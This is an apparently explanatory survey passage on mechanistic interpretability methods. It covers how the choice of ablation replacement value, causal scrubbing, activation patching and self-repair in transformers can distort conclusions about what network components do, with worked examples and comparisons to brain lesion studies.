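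Statisticians ran into a related problem with permutation importance, which Breiman introduced in 2001. It shuffles one column of a dataset and measures how much worse a model's predictions become. Every shuffled value is a real one, but the combinations may be impossible. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) gives the examples of children who are retired and people who finished high school before they were born. For a linear model fitted by least squares this does no harm. A derivation in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) gives the expected increase in squared error from shuffling feature $j$ as

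$$2\hat\beta_j^2 \sum_i (x_{ij} - \bar{x}_j)^2$$

which depends only on the feature's coefficient $\hat\beta_j$ and its spread. A more flexible model may do anything on impossible rows. The paper's full title states its conclusion, that measuring a variable's importance requires "at least one more model". *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* avoids this by restricting the shuffling so that rows stay plausible.

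The same fault can occur inside a network. Suppose two activations always agree, both $+1$ or both $-1$, and the next layer multiplies them, so the result is always 1. Resampling one of them alone makes them disagree half the time, which gives a result of $-1$ that never occurs on ordinary inputs. The average squared error is 2. Setting the activation to zero instead gives a result of 0 and an error of 1, so here zero causes a smaller error than a value the network does produce.

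In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), Hase and colleagues noted that evaluations of explanations for text models typically deleted words or replaced them with fixed values. They argued for replacements that keep the input looking like ordinary data.

### Removing parts of a transformer

Setting a block's output to zero is appealing in a transformer because it removes the block's term from the residual stream. Michel and colleagues were removing attention heads by 2019. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) lists other users of zero ablation, including Olsson and colleagues (2022), Geva and colleagues (2023), and Baan and colleagues (2019), who studied attention heads in summarisation models. All of this work came after ROAR. The list doesn't record who also tried other replacement values,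 so it can't show on its own that anyone neglected the older warning. But as late as 2024, *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo) mentioned a suggestion that zero ablation be the gold standard for interpretability research.

The table below lists the main alternatives. $A(x)$ is a component's value on input $x$, and $X'$ is another input drawn at random from the same set. The last column gives the result for the example where the next layer computes $h^2$, which is 1 without ablation.

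| Method | Replacement for $A(x)$ | Removes | Keeps | Result for $h^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | $0$ | Everything, including any constant contribution | Nothing | 0 |
| Noise | $A(x) + \varepsilon$ | Fine detail | A blurred copy of the original | 10 on average |
| Mean | $\mathbb{E}[A(X')]$ | All differences between inputs | The average contribution | 0 |
| Resample | $A(X')$ | The connection to the current input | The usual range of values | 1 |
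| Counterfactual | $A(\pi(x))$ | Whatever differs between $x$ and an altered version $\pi(x)$ | Whatever the two share | 1 |
| Optimal | $a^*$ | All differences between inputs | The constant that does least damage | 1 |

The figure for noise assumes a standard deviation three times that of the activation. Meng and colleagues used that factor in causal tracing, a method for finding where a model stores facts, though they added the noise to word embeddings. In counterfactual ablation, a researcher writes the altered input $\pi(x)$ by hand, for example by changing the names in a sentence.

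Optimal ablation is Li and Janson's proposal. If $M(X)$ is the model's normal output and $M_A(X, a)$ its output with the component fixed at $a$, they choose

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_X\, L\big(M_A(X, a),\, M(X)\big)$$

where the loss $L$ measures how far the two outputs differ. They find $a^*$ by gradient descent, starting from the mean. Their argument for it separates two ways in which a replacement can do damage. It deletes information about the current input, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. The false information can make the network treat the input as a different one, or it can clash with what other components carry, as in the example of the two activations that always agree.

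No input-independent replacement can do less damage than $a^*$. The loss from resampling, for instance, is an average of the losses from many fixed values, and an average can't be lower than its smallest member. Since $a^*$ also carries no information about the current input, any extra damage from another input-independent replacement must come from spoofing.

An optimal constant can still be a value the network never produces. In the example with two multiplied activations, the constant that minimises squared error is zero. Minimising damage and staying on distribution are therefore separate goals.

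### The case for resampling, and its false positives

Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues argued in a 2022 appendix to *Causal scrubbing* for using resampling to test claims of the form "this component doesn't matter for this behaviour". They raised three objections to using zero or the mean instead.

Replacing a component's activations with zero or with their mean takes the model off distribution without a principled justification. If the activations form a ring, for example, their mean falls in the empty middle. Zero is slightly easier to defend for a model trained with dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, but even then it is rarely clear how the model handles the zeroed activations.

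They also object that ablation can either raise or lower measured performance. For example, a model that predicts numbers might predict larger ones when an unimportant component is set to its mean. Mean ablation would then worsen predictions on data where the model already guesses too high, making the component look useful, but improve them on data where the model guesses too low.

Their remaining objection is that a constant removes variation the model may depend on. They imagine a model trained with dropout that normally uses components M1 and M2 but switches to M3 when M2 is zero. Zeroing M2 then does almost no harm, so M2 looks irrelevant. This is an instance of self-repair, in which other components make up for an ablated one. Resampling M2 gives the model wrong information without triggering the switch, so performance drops. They call this example somewhat unrealistic, but it counts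 against optimal ablation too, since gradient descent could settle on the constant that triggers the switch to M3.

These arguments rest on invented examples, with no mention of ROAR or permutation importance, so they look like a rediscovery. Li and Janson, by contrast, knowingly extend earlier work, since they point out that measuring a component's importance is closely related to the older statistical problem of measuring a variable's importance.

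Causal scrubbing uses resampling to test a whole explanation. The researcher states what each part of the network computes. The algorithm then replaces activations with ones from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. For the supposedly unimportant parts, it uses activations from any input. If the explanation is correct, the average loss should not change.

*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested the method on small programs whose workings were known. One program added four digits in a certain order, and each explanation claimed one of the 24 possible orders. The loss after scrubbing rose with the number of steps an explanation got wrong, as it should. But other false explanations passed. In one case, the right answer was 1 if exactly one of two input bits was 1, but the program returned the first bit and so was right half the time. Given an explanation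 that the program returned the second bit, causal scrubbing could randomise the first. The program was still right half the time, so the false explanation scored 100%.

This failure doesn't depend on a program that performs no better than chance. A second program added up a list of numbers whose last entry was always $+1$ or $-1$, then added 2 by mistake, so its error was always 2. The false explanation said that it ignored the last entry. When the algorithm swapped that entry at random, the error was 0 a quarter of the time, 4 a quarter of the time, and 2 otherwise:

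$$\tfrac14 \cdot 0 + \tfrac14 \cdot 4 + \tfrac12 \cdot 2 = 2$$

Random labels would have given an error of 6. The errors cancel only in the average, so checking individual examples would have shown that the explanation was false. Cancellation is more likely when the model performs badly on the task, because a swap can more easily improve its performance by accident.

Every replacement in these tests was a value that the program produces, so natural values don't guarantee a sound conclusion. A commenter on the post argued that causal scrubbing only derives a prediction from the explanation, and false explanations can make true predictions. On that view, a failed test is strong evidence against an explanation, while a passed test is much weaker evidence for it.

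### How far the choice changes the result

Much of the evidence comes from one task for GPT-2 Small. The prompt names two people, repeats one name as the giver of something, and stops where the receiver's name belongs. Wang and colleagues identified a circuit for this task by hand. When they replaced everything outside it with mean values, the circuit kept 87% of the model's usual preference for the right name over the wrong one.

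In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tried reasonable variations of that test on the same circuit. Resampling gave lower scores than using the mean. Ablating the connections between components, rather than their whole outputs, gave substantially higher scores, with a median well over 100% in one version. The score also rose with the number of prompts used to calculate the mean, and it depended on whether averaging came before or after conversion to a percentage. Scores for single prompts varied widely, and a few were in the tens of thousands of per cent. Miller and colleagues also compared seven earlier studies of language models and found that no two had used exactly the same procedure.

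They then studied tiny transformers whose weights are compiled from a written program, so the right answer is known. One transformer reports, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". A connection from its input to an attention head matters only because it carries each token's position, which is the same for every input. Zeroing the connection removes the positions and breaks the program, while resampling preserves them, much as it leaves $h^2$ at 1 in the example above.

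This had misled Conmy and colleagues (2023). They tested three algorithms for finding circuits, all of which used or approximated resampling, but compared the results with the connections needed under zero ablation. The algorithms appeared to miss part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues changed two of them to work on connections, compared all three with the circuit needed under resampling, and got a perfect match each time. This case comes close to the full pattern of a relearned pitfall, because the older warnings were available, the comparison lacked the relevant control, and a later study showed how that had affected the results.

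Li and Janson ablated one attention head or MLP block at a time on the task with two names and measured the damage from each kind of replacement. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of that under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling. If their argument about spoofing is right, close to nine tenths of what zero ablation measured was an artefact of the value zero. The methods also ranked components differently. The rank correlation with counterfactual ablation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for resampling and mean ablation, and 0.59 for zero ablation.

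For whole circuits, they searched for the best circuit of 1,000 connections under each of four methods, and resampling did worst. Replacing everything outside the circuit with optimal constants gave a loss 32% lower than using counterfactual values, 62% lower than using the mean and 88% lower than resampling. Part of that advantage may come from the constants themselves, because gradient descent fits them to the task. A constant can't encode which name is right, but it can signal to later layers that a name comes next, and the circuit then gets credit for information that the constant supplied.

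The choice also affects where facts appear to be stored. In causal tracing, researchers corrupt the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", restore one part of the network to its original value, and measure how much of the right answer's probability returns. Li and Janson compared noise with an optimal constant as the corruption in GPT-2 XL. When groups of five attention layers were restored at the last word, recovery peaked at 20.2% with noise and 42.6% with the constant. Around layers 15 to 23, where little seems to happen, recovery still averaged 7.0% with noise, compared with 1.7% with the constant, so noise made facts appear to be spread over more of the network.

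In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), Zhang and Nanda had already compared noise with a simpler alternative, swapping the key words for others so that the corrupted prompt is still ordinary text. They built 145 pairs of such prompts about facts. Miller and colleagues cite their work for the claim that noise, like zero ablation, can take a model significantly off distribution.

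Resampling also did badly in a test on individual neurons. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) ablated random sets of neurons in four transformers. With half the attention neurons ablated, Mistral 7B's accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 60% to 51% when each neuron was set to its most common value, 50% with the mean, 48% with zero, and between 18 and 27% with resampling. Zero did little more harm than the mean because most of these neurons have values centred on zero. The one exception to resampling's poor results was in RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, where values from random tokens gave the lowest loss with 90% of neurons ablated.

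That comparison puts resampling at a disadvantage, because the argument for resampling assumes that the replacement values come from inputs like the test data, and Pochinkov and colleagues took theirs from random characters, random tokens or generated text. But Li and Janson drew theirs from the task itself and still found that resampling did more damage than using the mean. Whether the extra damage counts against resampling depends on what the researcher is measuring. It distorts an estimate of how much information the model loses without a component. But it is valid evidence against the claim that a component is irrelevant, because replacing an irrelevant component's value with another ordinary one should do no damage.

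### Dormant pathways

An unnatural state can also make a false hypothesis look true. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this happens when a patch copies only one direction $v$ of an activation from a run on input A into a run on input B:

$$h_B' = h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v$$

Take an activation with two entries. The first differs between the two inputs, but no later layer reads it. The second is zero on both inputs, but later layers would respond if it ever changed. So $h_A = (1, 0)$ and $h_B = (-1, 0)$, and the network ignores the difference between them. Now patch along $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. The two projections differ by $\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $(1, 1)$ and produces

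$$h_B' = (-1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)$$

The patch changes the second entry from 0 to 1, and the output changes as if the patch had copied a feature from A. Copying the whole activation instead would give $(1, 0)$ and leave the output unchanged. The patch has used the first entry, which does not affect the output, to activate the second, which is normally 0.

Researchers are likely to find such directions, because some unintentionally search for them. Distributed alignment search, a method from Geiger and colleagues, uses gradient descent to find directions whose patches change the output in the predicted way, and patching along $v$ does this perfectly. MLP blocks also contain many directions that could form part of one like $v$, because the matrix that maps their hidden activations back to the residual stream discards many directions. Activations along any of these may differ between inputs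 without affecting the output.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 on the task with two names, in an MLP block that contributes almost nothing to the known circuit. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that patching the direction lowered the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, while patching the whole block scored −8% on the same measure. Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that a small change to a layer's weights can alter a fact whether or not the layer stores it. Makelov and colleagues connect this finding to the illusion, explaining that such a change can work by opening a dormant pathway.

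Wu and colleagues argued in a 2024 reply that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. The mathematics leaves some room for that view. The same two-entry activation can be described along the directions $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. Its components along both directions differ between the inputs and affect the second entry, but their effects cancel. On this description, the patch reveals a real contribution that another one normally cancels. Makelov and colleagues give this description themselves, but they find it implausible that nearly every MLP block between two communicating components would contain such a pair. Under either description, the block has no net effect on ordinary inputs, so the patch can't show that the block is where the network carries out the task.

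Comparing the partial patch with the whole one is therefore a useful check, but it doesn't settle every case. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that patching one direction had a larger effect than patching the whole state, even though Makelov and colleagues had validated that direction by other experiments and present it as a success. Checking the size of the edit doesn't help much, because patching one direction never changes the activation by more than patching the whole state does.

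### How common are unnatural states?

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) checked whether three popular methods put a network into unnatural states: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and distributed alignment search. For each method, they measured the earth mover's distance between the altered and natural activations, which is the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into the other. In all three cases, the distance was greater than the baseline, which compared natural activations with themselves. The researchers stress that this doesn't invalidate the methods, since a change that later layers ignore is harmless for most purposes.

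A small example of theirs shows a harmful change. A network assigns an input to class A if the summed output of three units is positive, and one of these units computes

$$\max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

The class A activations are $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1, 0)$, and the class B activations are $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1, 1)$. The unit is inactive on all four. The average difference between the classes is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, and adding it to the first B activation gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$. This raises the unit's value to 0.5, which alone moves the input into class A. An experimenter would conclude that the average difference captures how the network recognises class A, although no class A input uses that unit. For the second B activation, the change to class A goes through a unit that some class A inputs do use, so the same intervention can be more misleading on one input than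 on another.

The example also shows that an average can represent its class poorly. The mean of the two class A activations is $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$. None of the three units responds to it, so the network does not assign it to class A.

An unnatural state may also have no effect on the output in one context but change it in another. Grant and colleagues extend the example with a context signal that is too weak to produce a third class, C, by itself but does produce it after the intervention. Because no experimenter can test every context, Grant and colleagues recommend trying an intervention in several contexts and reporting how far it moves the activations. They also suggest checking which units become active only under the intervention, which software could do automatically.

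Their proposed remedy is to penalise unnatural states while searching for a direction. For each patched activation $\hat{h}$, they take natural activations in which the variables of interest have the values that the patch is meant to produce, and average them to get a target $h_{\text{CL}}$. The search then also minimises

$$\tfrac12 \lVert \hat{h} - h_{\text{CL}} \rVert^2 - \tfrac12 \cos(\hat{h}, h_{\text{CL}})$$

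In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small weight on this penalty brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without making the patches less accurate. On artificial data, a version applied only to the relevant directions cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99%. The directions it found also worked better on classes left out of the search.

The penalty brings activations closer to natural ones, but Grant and colleagues say this only reduces the risk of opening hidden pathways and doesn't rule it out. They also say they have no general way to tell harmful changes from harmless ones. In addition, the penalty's target is an average, and in their own example the network never produces that average value.

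### Matching the replacement to the question

Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of replacement value partly defines the task. In the prompts with two names, the model has to predict both that a name comes next and which name it is. Mean values from similar prompts still carry the information that a name comes next, so a circuit tested with them only has to determine which name. Zero ablation removes that information, so the circuit has to determine both.

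Li and Janson argue instead that there is a single underlying question, how well the model could do without the component, and that optimal ablation gives its unique answer. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because someone still has to choose the inputs, and that choice determines what counts as part of the task. Their constant is optimal for the chosen inputs, so if every input calls for a name, the constant can supply that fact just as the mean does.

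Zero and the mean are natural choices when the goal is to delete part of a model, because the ablated model is the one that will be used. Zeroing a head is equivalent to removing it, and fixing it at its mean is equivalent to replacing it with a constant. García-Carrasco and colleagues used both methods to shrink GPT-2 Small to the parts needed for completing acronyms. With zero ablation, they could remove up to 20% of the model before accuracy collapsed. With mean ablation, they removed 33%, leaving only two attention heads and all the MLP blocks, and accuracy stayed at 100%. So a model that fails when a head is zeroed may still work when a constant replaces that head.

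For claims about how a model works, trying several replacement values can show what a component contributes. If zeroing the component does damage but resampling it does not, the component may supply something that is the same for every input, as with the token positions in the compiled program. The damage may also come from the unfamiliar value. If resampling does damage but a well-chosen constant does not, the wrong information from resampling probably caused it, unless the constant has switched on a backup.

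## If removing a part changes nothing, is the part unimportant?

Whatever replacement value a researcher chooses, an ablation can miss a component's role if another component makes up for the loss. Suppose a network computes

$$y = a + b, \qquad b = \max(0,\; 1 - a)$$

and $a$ is 1 on ordinary inputs. Then $b$ is 0, and $a$ supplies the whole output. Setting $a$ to zero raises $b$ to 1, so $y$ stays at 1 and $a$ looks irrelevant. Setting $b$ to zero changes nothing either, because it is already zero. The output falls to 0 only if both are set to zero.

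McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use two terms from causal inference to describe this situation. The total effect of changing $a$ is the change in the output when everything that depends on $a$ can respond. The direct effect is the change when every other component keeps its ordinary value, which for $b$ is 0:

$$\mathrm{TE} = y(a \leftarrow 0) - y = 1 - 1 = 0$$

$$\mathrm{DE} = y(a \leftarrow 0,\; b \leftarrow 0) - y = 0 - 1 = -1$$

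An ordinary ablation measures a component's total effect. In a transformer, the component's direct effect on a token's logit comes from its own term in the final sum, with the normalisation scale held fixed.

The direct effect doesn't reveal every hidden cause. In a network that computes $y = \min(1,\, a + c)$ with $a = c = 1$, removing $a$ leaves the output at 1 without changing $c$, so both effects are zero. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) calls this overdetermination, when several causes are each sufficient. In preemption, one cause keeps another from acting, as $a$ does with $b$. Preemption may be easier to discover because a researcher can remove the components already found and see whether new ones start to matter, while it isn't clear where to search for overdetermination.

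### Brain lesions

Neuroscientists met the same problem when they inferred a brain region's function from the abilities patients lost after damage to it. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* lists the plasticity of the injured brain among the drawbacks of such inferences. It also cites Young and colleagues on the unreliability of dissociations, in which damage impairs one ability but spares another. If two regions can each support an ability, its survival after damage to one doesn't show that the damaged region played no part in it. Sometimes only particular combinations of lesions produce a deficit. The simulation study *Degeneracy and Redundancy in Active Inference* treats this as a hallmark of brains in which different structures can serve the same function.

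*Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* tested how much this affects the methods. It used the damage recorded in 581 stroke patients, divided the brain into 41 areas, and simulated functions that depended on one or two areas, including redundant pairs. Methods that examined one area at a time did considerably worse than methods that considered many areas together. They also linked functions to areas that had no role in them, probably because a stroke tends to damage neighbouring areas together.

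Researchers who knew about redundancy did not always design experiments around it. In *Neural circuit function redundancy in brain disorders*, Mizusaki and O'Donnell (2021) write that redundancy is ubiquitous in the nervous system, but that until recently very little research on brain disorders had considered its implications.

The comparison with brains has limits. A brain may reorganise in the months after a stroke, but a network's weights stay fixed during an ablation, so any compensation must come from connections that already exist. Experimenters can also remove any combination of components from a network, while neurologists have to work with whatever damage their patients have.

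### Single units in image classifiers

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, ablated units in image classifiers to test whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. They measured a unit's selectivity as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation for the class that excites it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ its average for all the others. Selectivity barely predicted the damage from ablation in a small network for handwritten digits (a rank correlation of 0.095). In a convolutional network for small photographs, the more selective units mattered less (−0.428). Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might even harm performance.

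Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that the damage doesn't show up in overall accuracy. They removed a unit that responds to beds from a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy went from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. A 23-point fall in one of 365 equally common classes lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Chance will inflate the largest of 365 changes, but the classes that suffered most matched what the removed units respond to. Removing more selective units also tended to do more damage to the worst-affected class. The two papers' measurements are therefore compatible, and overall accuracy barely changed because it averages over classes, not because other units compensated for the missing one.

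Morcos and colleagues reasoned that a network trained with dropout could copy information into just enough other units to withstand the dropout rate used in training. In their tests, such networks lost little accuracy until the share of ablated units passed that rate. Beyond it, accuracy fell much faster in networks that had memorised random labels than in networks trained on real ones. Removing only a few units would therefore have made the memorising networks look robust.

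Later studies of selective units disagreed. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) suggests this could be because the studies relied on ablating one unit at a time. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that an earlier study ablated groups of neurons and found that selectivity could be beneficial.

### Backup heads

The problem appeared again in GPT-2 Small's circuit for the two-name task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had found three "name mover" heads that copy the right name to the output. Since most kinds of head in the circuit came in several copies, the team checked for name movers they had missed by ablating all three together. To their surprise, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%. When they measured direct effects again, they found that other heads were now supplying the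 name, and they labelled the eight strongest "backup name movers". Before the ablation, four of these had behaved much like name movers, while the rest had behaved differently, for example by copying both names equally.

Wang and colleagues saw that this undermines the usual test of a circuit, which is whether it performs like the whole model. If a model runs two identical circuits and needs only one to succeed, either circuit passes, so the explanation isn't unique. They therefore added a test of completeness. For a circuit $C$ in a model $M$, with $F$ the average preference for the right name, they remove the same set of components $K$ from both and require that

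$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|$$

stay small for every $K$ inside the circuit. If $C$ is one of two identical circuits and $K$ is all of $C$, the model still works but the circuit does not, which exposes the missing half.

The circuit passed when $K$ was a random set or a single class of heads. It failed when $K$ was chosen greedily to maximize the difference, which reached 3.09, compared with the intact model's preference of 3.56. A simpler circuit without the backup heads matched the whole model more closely than the full circuit did (a gap of 0.1 compared with 0.46), but even random sets showed that it was incomplete. Similarly, the model could do without any single MLP block except the first, but it failed when all the later blocks were removed together.

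### The Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout had produced the backups. McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family, which was trained without dropout. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, although it may still have contributed to it in GPT-2.

The experiment used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport a named person plays. For each prompt, the researchers replaced one layer's attention or MLP output at the last token with its values from 15 other prompts. They measured every layer's direct effect on the model's top answer before and after. For most prompts and layers, the ablation did less damage than losing the layer's direct effect alone would have done, even though it could also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating the attention block in layer 18 made the one in layer 20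 contribute more.

Late MLP blocks also contributed to the compensation. They lower the logit of the top answer in the intact model, but lower it less when an attention block that promotes that answer is removed. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, compensation explained 92% of the variance in later layers' changes, which measures how predictable the response was, not how much of the lost logit it restored.

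The 70% figure combines two mechanisms with different implications. Suppose a component adds 1 to a logit and a later block responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. No backup is involved, and the ablation correctly measures the component's net contribution. But if a backup $b$ fully replaces $a$ when $a$ is removed, the ablation shows zero effect even though $a$ was supplying the entire output.

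### Self-repair and layer normalisation

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, which is less drastic than ablating a whole layer and covers a wider range of text than factual prompts. They tested Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data and repeated the work on other models. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head normally adds 0.5 directly to that logit and ablating it lowers the logit by 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

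Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it more than made up for removing a head, so the model did better without that head. Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair, although no attention or MLP block comes after them.

Layer normalisation explains how this can happen. Let $S$ be the number by which the final normalisation divides the residual stream, and $S'$ its value after the ablation. When no other component responds, the change in the logit is

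$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

Ablating a head often makes $S'$ smaller than $S$, which amplifies the other contributions to the logit. Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$ instead of $-0.5$, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's lost contribution.

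Rushing and Nanda estimate that, on the tokens where a head matters most, normalisation makes up for around 30% of its direct effect on average. They treat this as a rough indication. It may be too high, because they counted negative values as zero before averaging. They also describe the figure as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. The replacement value also matters. For one head chosen to illustrate the effect, the scale shrank on about 91% of tokens with resampling and on all tokens with zero ablation.

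Individual neurons also compensated after one attention head was removed. In Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last MLP block often made up for a tenth of the head's direct effect, though different neurons did so on different prompts.

Researchers already knew by 2022 that networks contain redundant parts. Michel and colleagues had shown three years earlier that many attention heads could be removed from transformers without much loss, and Wang and colleagues cite them. Wang and colleagues were looking for redundant copies, so they had not ignored the old warning, though the result still surprised them. The two later studies are deliberate extensions of theirs. There is less evidence that researchers had used the method on transformers without the needed control, though McGrath and colleagues came across the effect while working on automated ablations that would have relied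 on total effects.

Work on transformers added evidence that later components change their output within a single run, and that part of the compensation is a by-product of normalisation. The name "backup" may be misleading. Rushing and Nanda point out that some backup name movers also move names in ordinary text. They speculate that several heads can do the same job and that later ones act only if it hasn't been done yet, but they note that the model doesn't appear to compensate for the loss of some basic copying heads.

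Rushing and Nanda think the harm to circuit research is limited. A few components matter far more than the rest, so an effect that shrinks by half will usually still stand out. That argument doesn't apply to components near the threshold, or to narrow tasks like the one with two names, where the repair was almost complete.

### Does a circuit belong to its task?

An ablation that does cause damage raises a related problem, because the component may be needed for every task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, examined six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models of up to 4 billion parameters. They used two methods, EAP-IG and RelP, that estimate each unit's importance from gradients. For each example, they kept the top 10% of units, and a task's circuit consisted of the units selected in at least half of its examples. They measured necessity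 by zeroing the circuit $S$ and comparing the accuracy with that after zeroing a random control set $R$ of the same size:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}(R) - \mathrm{acc}(S)}{\mathrm{acc}(\text{intact})}$$

The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average accuracy it loses when the other tasks' circuits are ablated. Reuse is the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. In the table, reuse is a median and the other figures are means.

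| Units | Method | Reuse (%) | Necessity, zero / mean ablation | Specificity gap in points, zero / mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6 | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.7 / 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4 | 0.11 / 0.14 | 5.4 / 6.9 |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9 | 0.49 / 0.49 | 29.4 / 36.1 |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5 | 0.50 / 0.45 | 26.8 / 30.7 |

Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were consistent across examples, but ablating one task's circuit hurt performance on another task almost as much as ablating that task's own circuit. Neuron circuits were much more task-specific, but they shared few neurons across examples.

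The necessity scores for EAP-IG's larger units need some caution. The control is supposed to contain as many MLP blocks as the circuit, but in Gemma 2 2B, a circuit of about 24 components is almost all MLP blocks. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so too few remain for a matching control. The specificity gap avoids this problem by comparing circuits with each other. Removing nearly every MLP block unsurprisingly harms all tasks.

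Zero and mean ablation agreed closely. For the larger units, the accuracy losses they caused had a correlation of 0.97. But both methods replace a unit's output with a constant. Li and Subramani did not test resampling, which can disagree with both, as it did for $h^2$.

Some of Li and Subramani's null results have simple explanations. Gemma 2 2B was right only 51% of the time on true-or-false logic problems, so an ablation could hardly make it worse. On the task with two names, accuracy stayed at 100% after zeroing the 256 sparse autoencoder features that the examples shared. But zeroing each example's own top features reduced the right name's probability by a factor of more than 100,000. Li and Subramani infer that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ between examples. That is plausible, but each example's own set contained over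 1,000 features, so the larger number of zeroed features may explain part of the difference.

### Null results and joint ablations

A null result is evidence that the rest of the network can produce the measured output without the component, on the inputs tested and with the replacement value used. That is enough for making a model smaller. It does not show that the component does nothing in the intact network, or that it can safely be removed along with others. Before calling a component unimportant, a researcher should check that the model can do the task, look at individual classes and examples, and measure the component's direct effect.

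Joint ablations can then reveal redundancy. The interaction between two components is the effect of removing both minus the effects of removing each alone. For $a$ and $b$, it is $-1 - 0 - 0 = -1$, so either can compensate for the loss of the other.

Researchers can rarely test every combination of components. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. A practical start is to remove components whose direct effect is much larger than their total effect, repeat the search, and look for components that have become important. This would find $b$, but not the pair in $\min(1,\, a + c)$, which requires a search over sets. Large joint ablations also do general damage and can create unnatural states, so they need ablations of random sets of the same size and type as controls.

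Joint ablations still don't show which component produces the output on an ordinary input. One of the better-performing methods in the stroke simulations uses Shapley values, which average a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could be added. In the example, whichever of $a$ and $b$ is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing, so each receives half the credit even though $b$ is inactive on ordinary inputs. The direct effects of removal, $-1$ for $a$ and 0 for $b$, distinguish the two parts.

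## Does a saliency map describe the model or only the input?

A saliency map may hardly depend on the network's weights, whereas an ablation changes something inside the network. Some popular saliency methods produce nearly the same map for a trained model as for one with random weights.

A linear model shows how this can happen. Take a row of five pixels in which black is 0 and white is 1, and let the class score be $S = \sum_i w_i x_i$. The gradient for pixel $i$ is $w_i$, so multiplying gradient by input gives the pixel a score of

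$$s_i = x_i \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} = w_i x_i$$

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Trained weights | 2 | −1 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| Scores with trained weights | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Random weights | −1 | 2 | −2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Scores with random weights | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.5 | 0 |

Black pixels score zero whatever the weights are, so the outline of the white object appears in both maps. The maps rank the pixels identically if they show only the size of each score (a rank correlation of 1), but the correlation is −0.25 if the signs are included.

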